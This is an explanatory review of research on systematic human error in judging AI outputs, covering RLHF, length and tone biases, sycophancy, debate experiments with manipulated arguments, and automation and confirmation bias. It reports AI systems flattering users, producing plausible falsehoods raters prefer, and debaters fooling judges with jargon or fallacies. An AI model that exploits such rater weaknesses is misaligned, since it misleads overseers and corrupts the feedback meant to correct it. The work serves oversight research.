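# Systematic human error in evaluating AI outputs

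## What makes a judging error systematic, and why it matters for AI

A judge is whoever decides that an AI system's output is correct or better than another. Judges are usually people, though some experiments use an AI model. They sometimes make mistakes, and their errors are systematic when they lean consistently in one direction. Psychologists have catalogued such biases in human judgement for decades. These biases matter for AI because developers train AI systems on human judgements, so a system can learn a mistake that many judges share.

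### Where human verdicts enter AI development

Judging errors reach AI models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people several of a model's answers to the same request and ask which is best. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then use its scores to train the original model, which gradually shifts towards outputs that people rate highly. No step checks the raters' choices against the facts. If raters tend to prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model will give polished wrong answers high scores.

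People also mark models' answers in tests, review proofs and papers by AI systems, audit models and monitor AI agents. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find that human judgement is involved at every stage of developers' efforts to make AI systems behave as people want. They are struck by how little anyone has studied the psychology of that judgement.

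Developers now let AI models supply some of the feedback, but according to Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". They include constitutional AI, in which a model rates outputs against principles that people wrote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the move to AI feedback as one more reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting these systems. These claims can both be true, and if fewer human verdicts steer more AI behaviour, each mistake that judges share affects more of that behaviour.

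Judging is also getting harder. In 2020 a rater might have compared two summaries of a news story, while today a rater may face a long program, a proof or the record of several hours of an agent's work. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items with reliable reference answers. The tasks included checking facts and spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI. Panels of three unaided raters, taking the most common answer, were right on 62.5% of the items. Sonnet, a model by the AI company Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The researchers had picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so these figures don't show how often people err on everyday material. They do show that on hard material an ordinary panel may be no more accurate overall than the kind of system it is supposed to check.

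Scalable oversight, sometimes called amplified oversight, refers to methods that aim to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. These methods usually turn a question the judge cannot answer into easier ones that the judge can. For example, an AI assistant might point the judge to a suspicious line in a program, or two AIs might argue for opposing answers to the judge, a protocol called debate.

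### The problem as the UK AI Security Institute states it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has described the difficulty more precisely than most. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, considers a model in training that produces text, code or actions, and human raters who say which outputs they prefer. Other AI systems may help the raters, but the raters and these systems are all less expert than the model.

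AISI assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time. Without that assumption, a rater's verdict could reflect taste but could not be wrong. AISI also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do. AISI's example is a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Because the raters' verdicts train the model, a rater's error slightly changes how the model behaves, unlike a patient's misjudgment of a surgeon, which doesn't change how the surgeon operates. Each further error of the same kind changes the model again.

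AISI asks how, given all this, to get the model to produce outputs that are good rather than ones that only look good. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which flawed or self-interested participants still reach a good result. On that view, it would be enough to arrange the rating so that raters' biases do little damage, even if the biases remain.

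### Random error shrinks with numbers and systematic error grows

Suppose 101 judges answer the same question independently, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. On average about 61 of them will be right, give or take five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which happens about 2% of the time. So the majority verdict is right about 98% of the time, even though each judge is rather poor, because their errors are random, meaning they vary from judge to judge, and so they cancel out.

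If instead each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the wrong answer is fluent and confident while the right one sounds odd, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With 1,001 judges, it would practically never be right. This error is systematic because judges tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell pointed out to AI researchers that a majority vote can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones or weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

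Real tasks mix both kinds of question, so a high average can hide systematic errors. Imagine 100 questions, 80 that judges usually get right and 20 that mislead most of them. A single judge gets 56% of the 100 right, and a majority vote of 101 judges gets about 79% right. But on the 20 misleading questions, accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. Pooling the judges removes the scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones, which a model could learn to exploit.

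Whether an error is systematic can depend on how many people do the judging. One rater's personal dislike of bullet points adds only random error to a pool of thousands. If a small company uses that rater for everything, the dislike biases all its judgments in the same direction and enters the training data.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of verdicts a judge gets right reflects both how well the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones and how strongly the judge leans toward one verdict. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human monitoring of AI systems, where the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong and may or may not be able to detect them.

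In signal detection theory, each output gives the judge some impression of correctness. Correct outputs tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The judge sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. The criterion, written c, is the position of that cut-off, and a judge with a low criterion accepts outputs readily, whether they are right or wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both sets follow bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

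Both numbers come from two observable rates. Call it a hit when the judge accepts a correct output and a false alarm when the judge accepts a wrong one. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026) use them in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

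Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Since z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(60%) about 0.25, d′ is about 1.03 and c about −0.77. The positive d′ means the judge can tell right from wrong to some degree, and the negative c means the judge is lenient. At these acceptance rates, the judge's accuracy depends on the share of correct answers in the set being judged.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy when half are correct | Accuracy when nine in ten are correct |
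|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (d′ = 1.03, c = −0.77) | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Neutral (d′ = 1.03, c = 0) | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

When nine in ten answers are correct, the lenient judge scores 85%, which is worse than the 90% a judge would score by accepting every answer unread. The neutral judge has the same sensitivity and catches far more wrong answers, but scores only 70%. So when a model is good, high accuracy among its human reviewers is weak evidence of whether they would notice when it fails.

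Leniency is sometimes appropriate. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common the signal is, on d′ and on how good or bad each outcome is. In a model of people who take advice from an AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise finds that readiness to accept helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. But if all mistakes are treated as equally bad and nine in ten answers are correct, the best cut-off for a judge with a d′ of 1.03 gives an accuracy of about 90.2% while catching only one wrong answer in twenty. That cut-off would be too lenient for reviewing a hospital's code, where missing an error could do much more harm than rejecting correct code.

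The distinction matters more when judgments are pooled. Suppose 101 independent judges vote on each answer, the majority decides, and every judge accepts each correct answer and each wrong answer at the lenient judge's rates. The panel will accept almost every correct answer and about 98% of the wrong ones, so when half the answers are correct, its accuracy is about 51%, compared with 65% for a single judge. But correct answers get about 91 acceptances and wrong ones about 61, so requiring 77 would sort them almost perfectly. Shared leniency can therefore be corrected if someone has measured it. If the judges instead find wrong answers more convincing than right ones, d′ is negative, and no stricter threshold will fix the problem.

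A criterion can also shift while accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three groups got a recommendation, either on its own, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fourth group got only the tools. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But in all three groups that saw a recommendation, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people working alone, so participants in those groups needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The group with only the tools showed no significant shift.

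Measuring only accuracy would have shown no effect from the design of the AI's help. Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their data don't support so strong a claim. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity and did not differ in their criterion, but the participants were lay people recruited online, and the task was a word puzzle.

### Untested facts about judges

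Every number in these examples requires somebody to know which outputs were correct. In 2019, Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, saw that AI safety had hardly begun to collect such numbers. They considered developers teaching an AI what people want by asking people many questions. If people answered reliably, they argued, the only uncertainties left would be about machine learning. Because people don't, whether the method works depends on facts about people that only experiments on people can establish.

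Irving and Askell gave several reasons why a person might fail to give the right answer even when one exists. The person may be biased, lack the relevant knowledge, or be unable to think the question through in the time available. Some answers also depend on the customs of a particular community. Methods meant to help the judge face the same problem. Irving and Askell suspected that debate between AIs would make good judges better but magnify the weaknesses of judges below some threshold of ability. They said the idea of a threshold was "only intuition" and that they did not know which side of it people fall on.

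Irving and Askell also pointed out that this can happen without a deceitful machine. A system that learns from human answers might have no standard of truth other than what people say is best, so it could produce plausible falsehoods simply because people preferred them.

AI systems of the time could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so the two proposed that people play the AIs' part. Their own informal trials show that judging can fail for mundane reasons. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, and one of the experts lied. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. This is only one anecdote, but when the wording of a question invites a misunderstanding, many laypeople could make the same mistake.

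*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, turns the call into a research agenda around five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and change with context. Their values differ and conflict. Their limited attention restricts how much material they can review. They have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Conflict over values differs from the other four because two people who want different things can disagree without either making an error.

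There is already a large literature on biases. In their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) list well-known distortions such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback behind commercial AI systems, but acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the judging of open-ended text. It is well established that people anchor on numbers, but how much anchoring affects someone comparing two chatbot essays still needs to be measured.

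### Why study errors where the answer is known

Irving and Askell pointed out that the questions that most need human oversight are the ones with no other source of truth, so nobody can measure whether the oversight worked. They proposed starting in verifiable domains, where a test, a proof, a record or an expert can establish the correct answer (the ground truth), and hiding that answer from the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two versions of this. Non-experts can judge work that an expert finds easy to check, or judges can assess attempts at a research problem that was solved too recently for the AI to have learned the answer.

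Ground-truth labels can be wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions that only just met that threshold, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong one time in ten.

Applying the findings to questions without a known answer is much harder to justify. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. Verifiable domains consist mostly of crisp tasks, and people working in them have had the chance to correct their mistakes against evidence. Physicists believed for decades in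 an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Where hypotheses are hard to check, as in much of psychology, this correction works less well, so error rates from checkable fields may well understate how often human judges err elsewhere.

Irving and Askell noted that expertise often fails to transfer from one field to another, though they hoped that skill at weighing arguments might. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors that no human colleague would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. They also expect AI systems to eventually offer arguments that people cannot follow at all.

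AISI's first assumption is doubtful for some questions. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) hold in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an AI's action is by definition out of line with human values if no human would endorse it, even under the best conditions for judging it. On such questions, informed human judgement is part of what makes the answer right, so an experimenter has no separate answer key to check it against.

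Irving and Askell worried mostly that experiments would make an oversight method look effective when it isn't. A human who plays a lying AI may lie badly, and the honest side then wins only because its opponent is a poor liar. They put more trust in comparisons between procedures. If judges are right 80% of the time under some procedure, that figure probably won't hold for future systems and harder questions, but a finding that one procedure reliably beats another might.

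## How length, style, flattery and speaking order sway judges

A writer can make an answer longer, friendlier or more confident without making it any more correct. If most judges then like it better, their error is systematic. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments, where they change the presentation and keep everything else as constant as they can, and in large collections of existing votes. These votes far outnumber the experimental judgments but are harder to interpret, because a long answer usually differs from a short one in more than length.

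### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a request to two AI models, read both answers and vote for the better one. Its operators rank the models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength score and predicts how often one will beat another from the difference between their scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style to this regression. For a single style feature, the chance that a voter prefers answer A to answer B becomes:

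P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + β·(s_A − s_B))

q is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, s is the amount of the style feature, such as length, and β is how strongly votes depend on that feature. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) is 50% and σ(1) is about 73%. The regression fits q and β to all the votes together. It can separate their effects because a model's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter.

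Suppose model B is a little stronger than model A, so that q_A − q_B is −0.2. When their answers are equally long, A wins σ(−0.2), or 45%, of the votes. If β is 0.25 and A's answer is one unit longer, the sum in the brackets rises to 0.05 and A wins 51%. If it is two units longer, the sum is 0.3 and A wins 57%, although nothing else about either model has changed.

LMSYS measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) are therefore only 2% of the total when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but a third when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable. The coefficient for length was 0.249, far larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold type (0.019). If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by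 that much wins about 56% of the votes between equally strong models.

Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Even a 56% share can affect the rankings, because models near the top are close together and some of them are consistently wordy. When LMSYS included both length and formatting in the regression, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

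β measures voters' bias only if the extra length is worth nothing to the reader. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle's brake cable may be better off with eight steps than with three, and may follow them more easily in a numbered list. In that case, voting for the longer answer is good judgement, and a ranking that removes the effect of length penalises the model for being useful.

The regression also doesn't account for differences in quality between a model's own answers, because q measures the model's strength across all of them. If a model does better when it writes out its reasoning, those answers will be both longer and more often right, and the regression will attribute their success to length. LMSYS raised this example and acknowledged that its analysis was observational. The adjusted score doesn't measure correctness either, since it still reflects everything else voters liked.

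Sometimes length has no value in itself but tends to go with correct answers. A judge who can't check the answer might then reasonably treat length as a clue, at least until a model learns to pad. Waiting time is more clearly a source of bias, because a delay may annoy a voter but doesn't make the answer wrong. Scale AI, which runs a similar leaderboard, corrects its rankings for loading time as well as for length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

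AI judges also favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this kind of regression to AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model judges the answers. After the correction, the test's rankings agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, and developers could gain less by making their models wordier. Since the Arena's voters also favour long answers, the better agreement suggests that the AI judge had favoured them even more than people do, but it doesn't show that the corrected rankings are free of the bias.

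An experimenter can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the answer the same and changing only its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with exam questions and trivia in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the main experiment on presentation, 179 of the study's 301 participants saw explanations of three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence.

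Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when answers with longer explanations were no more accurate. The usual defence of length is weak here, because lengthening the explanation of a fixed answer can't make that answer more likely to be true.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right when they saw the models' ordinary explanations, but that result is less clear-cut. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who assumed that a model would do as well as usual would have overestimated it. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, though. When the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

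### Confident tone and technical language

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and emoji to the Arena regression. An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the time and a negative one 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so some of the advantage may exist because better models also write more positively. In the regression, which controls for model strength, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. Emoji made almost no difference.

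Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, so judges don't always prefer the more positive answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who ask the chatbot to make fun of them and so want insults in the answer.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed that a confident tone affects how people judge facts. The researchers gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either with authority or with caution, as if they didn't know the subject, and kept the tasks and models the same. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed. Because the instruction could change the facts as well as the tone, the researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

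The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall. They missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers. The researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers, who admitted that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The published rates don't show whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to see (a change in sensitivity) or makes raters less willing to report them (a change in criterion). Different groups of raters judged assertiveness and overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone can't show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since better answers may sound more assertive.

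Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different request, and told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch did not make their facts any worse. The raters still marked them down for factual errors, apparently because their general impression of an answer affected how they judged its details.

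Raters also gave factual errors surprisingly little weight. When Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with the errors that other raters had marked, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) likewise found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the researchers replaced the single overall score with separate scores for several qualities, AI judges became noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers' ratings didn't improve significantly.

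The evidence that technical language fools people is weaker. Hosking and colleagues also had the models answer either in long words and technical terms or in language suited to a child. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in both, missing that the complex answers had fewer by the researchers' count. But they rated the complex answers somewhat higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.53, and wrongly thought them less repetitive.

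Everyday users may be swayed by similar signals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Agreement with the judge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also examined existing records of which answers people preferred, and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. The researchers concluded that human preferences probably contributed to sycophancy.

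But users are often right, and an assistant that agrees with them is then correct. To tell whether raters favour agreement itself, we need to see what they choose when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined this question in three collections of human choices. In the first, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The second came from Chatbot Arena's voters. In the third, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers.

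An AI model graded whether each user's claim was valid and scored the answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to openly endorsing the claim. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

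| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. In the remaining comparisons, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

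The figure of +23.4 is harder to excuse, because Chatbot Arena users clearly favoured answers that agreed with their invalid claims about morals or relationships. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge responses to their own claims, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked only to imagine themselves in that position. As claims became more consequential, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in the Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

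The three collections contain different requests and different models' answers, so we can't attribute the contrast to the voters alone. No one varied agreement while holding the rest of an answer fixed, so the more agreeable answer may also have been longer or better written. The comparison does show that the preference for agreement varies across the collections, and that a developer who collects users' votes on answers about their own opinions should expect a stronger preference than the average suggests.

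### Manipulated arguments about known culprits

An experiment at Brown University in October 2026 combined several of these features. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most suspected. Each model first presented the facts that suited its case, then made its accusation, and finally answered its opponent. Participants, who hadn't read the story, had to pick the guilty suspect from the debate alone.

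The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early point and treats it as the standard against which to weigh everything else.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on bad logic, for example by pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms that add no evidence.
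- **Verbosity:** the debater makes a longer case with more supporting detail.

Liu and colleagues produced two versions of every style for each side. Adding one plain debate per story brought the total to 68. They recruited 400 people and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, leaving 369. Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for finding the culprit.

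When the side that spoke first used one of the four styles, 66.9% of participants chose it, compared with 49.7% when the other side used one. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average gain for the manipulated side. They manipulated the culprit's side as often as the innocent suspect's, so the gain doesn't come from the manipulated side being right more often.

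| Style | Gain for the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the four styles is statistically significant, but none is significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people judged each style. The results don't show which styles work, including whether jargon fools people, or that any style works better than another.

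Verbosity has the largest estimate but is the least convincing as a bias. Liu and colleagues made the verbose side longer by giving it a second reason for its conclusion, with further facts from the story. A judge who finds two reasons more persuasive than one may be reasoning well, so part of the 8.6 points may not be an error. The same difficulty arises with β in the Arena regression. The other three estimates are all positive and average just under 8 points, so verbosity probably isn't responsible for the whole result.

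In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants chose side A, slightly more than when a manipulation favored side A. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so that figure could easily be ten points off. The comparison between the two manipulated groups is therefore more reliable than the apparent finding that the manipulations helped side B a great deal and side A not at all.

Liu and colleagues also selected the manipulations for effectiveness. Before any person saw a manipulated debate, six AI models judged it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or wordiness might have a smaller effect. The figure may still be the more relevant one for AI oversight, since training also favours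 tactics that win. But these debaters were following instructions, and the experiment didn't test whether models would learn such tactics unprompted.

A more serious limit on what the study shows about debate is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and left the opponent's as they were in the plain debate. A real opponent could have pointed out the false choice or translated the jargon into plain English. The design also can't show whether debate helps judges overall.

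It is also uncertain how far the result extends, because it comes from only four stories. The interval from 2.9 to 14.2 allows for chance differences between participants but not between stories. Another four mysteries might give a noticeably larger or smaller effect, and the effect for scientific disputes might differ more.

Participants were poor at noticing the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Treating a correct report of bias as a hit gives a d′ of about 0.17, barely better than guessing. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side and 11% the style. Familiarity with a style didn't protect people from it. The most confident participants were right less than half the time.

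Those who named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. The verdict may also have influenced the answer about bias, because that question came afterwards and people may be reluctant to call the side they have just chosen biased. Those who spotted the manipulated side identified the culprit about as often as the others did, 52% of the time compared with 51%.

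### Speaking order

Earlier studies found that AI judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position. Liu and colleagues report a large effect of this kind in people. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order accounts for these gaps, it matters more than any of the four styles.

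The design doesn't allow that conclusion. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Nobody judged the same story in both orders, so an effect of speaking first can't be distinguished from a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories. Liu and colleagues write that they balanced the order so that it wouldn't distort the comparison. They did balance it against the manipulations, so this problem doesn't affect the 8.6 points.

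Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. The difference could come from speaking order, from debates that happened to favour the truth in the two higher-scoring stories, or from both.

Some evidence suggests that order played a part. Readers of the original mysteries had found the culprits in the second pair of stories at least as easy to identify as those in the first. When the six AI models judged the plain debates, they gave 8 correct verdicts out of 12 on the second pair and 5 out of 12 on the first. So the second pair doesn't seem to have been harder in general. But the participants didn't read the original mysteries, and they didn't read the debates the way an AI model would. Four stories are also too few to rule out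 chance. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to produce each story's debate in both orders and show each version to different people.

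## Deferring to the AI and confirming its answer

In the detective-story debates, participants had no reason to trust one AI more than the other. People who judge AI outputs usually see a single model's answer and know that its answers tend to be right. This knowledge can lead them to accept the answer because a machine gave it and pay too little attention to evidence against it, which is automation bias. If they then investigate, they may seek and favour evidence for what they already believe, which is confirmation bias. A judge who began with mild trust can end up almost certain of a wrong answer and feel that they have checked it.

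Automation bias long predates chatbots, and researchers have studied it in aviation and other fields. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in its review of earlier research that people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in work with modern AI too, including medical diagnosis. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

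### When trusting the AI makes sense

Accepting every answer can be more accurate than checking, as it was in the earlier example where nine in ten answers were correct. To see when checking pays, suppose a model is right on a share p of two-option questions. A judge wrongly rejects a share r of its correct answers and catches a share w of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then:

accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

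A judge who accepts every answer is right with probability p, the model's accuracy. To do better, the judge needs w/r to be greater than p/(1 − p), where w is the share of wrong answers they reject and r is the share of correct answers they reject. If the model is right 75% of the time, the threshold is 3, so a judge who rejects 10% of the correct answers must also reject more than 30% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19, and a judge who rejects 10% of the correct answers would do worse than one who accepts everything, even if they caught every error.

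As models improve, average accuracy becomes a weaker reason to check their answers. But if developers train a model on the verdicts of a judge who always defers to it, they reward the model for whatever it already says and can't use the verdicts to identify its wrong answers.

It also makes sense to interpret new evidence in the light of what one already believes. Take a judge who is 75% confident in the model's answer and searches the web for evidence against it. Suppose the search would turn up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and for 5% of right ones. If it turns up nothing, the judge should become 83% confident, by Bayes' rule:

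(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 0.83

That is the right response even when the answer is wrong. If the search finds a contradiction, confidence should drop to 27%. Across all the wrong answers, the judge's average confidence would fall from 75% to about 60%. A judge who then chose the more likely answer each time would be right on 81% of the questions.

One way to look for confirmation bias is to check whether research raises judges' average confidence in wrong answers. The average matters because one judge may reasonably become more confident in one wrong answer. If the average rises, either the judges are reading the evidence too favourably or the evidence itself is misleading.

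### Judges who researched the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran this kind of experiment with 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing by a single word, better translated an English sentence about crying at a funeral.

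Participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and moved the slider again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without a chatbot, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

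Participants who had this guidance were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%. At 20 minutes per question, the research came to about 16 hours per person.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. Many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support. One participant, who was wrong, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

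Finding no mistake is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have exposed one, and these searches often would not have. Experts who examined the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. If a search exposes one wrong answer in ten and casts doubt on one right answer in twenty, a judge who is 75% confident in an answer should become only 76% confident after finding nothing wrong.

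Participants did, however, move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 0.72 in log odds, so the odds they gave to its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to become more doubtful of the wrong ones on average. The guidance didn't help with this, because participants who had it moved as far towards wrong answers as those who didn't, and less far towards right ones.

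Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. The explanations are consistent with that, but the numbers alone can't establish it. GPT-4 may have answered some of the 12 questions incorrectly because of a misconception that is widespread online, which would have misled an open-minded reader too. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to do the research without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the groups on those 12 questions.

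Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) come close to such a comparison in the extended version of their paper, where ten more people, not assigned at random, answered the questions using web search alone. They were right 73% of the time, so seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have added little or nothing to average accuracy. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the participants who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

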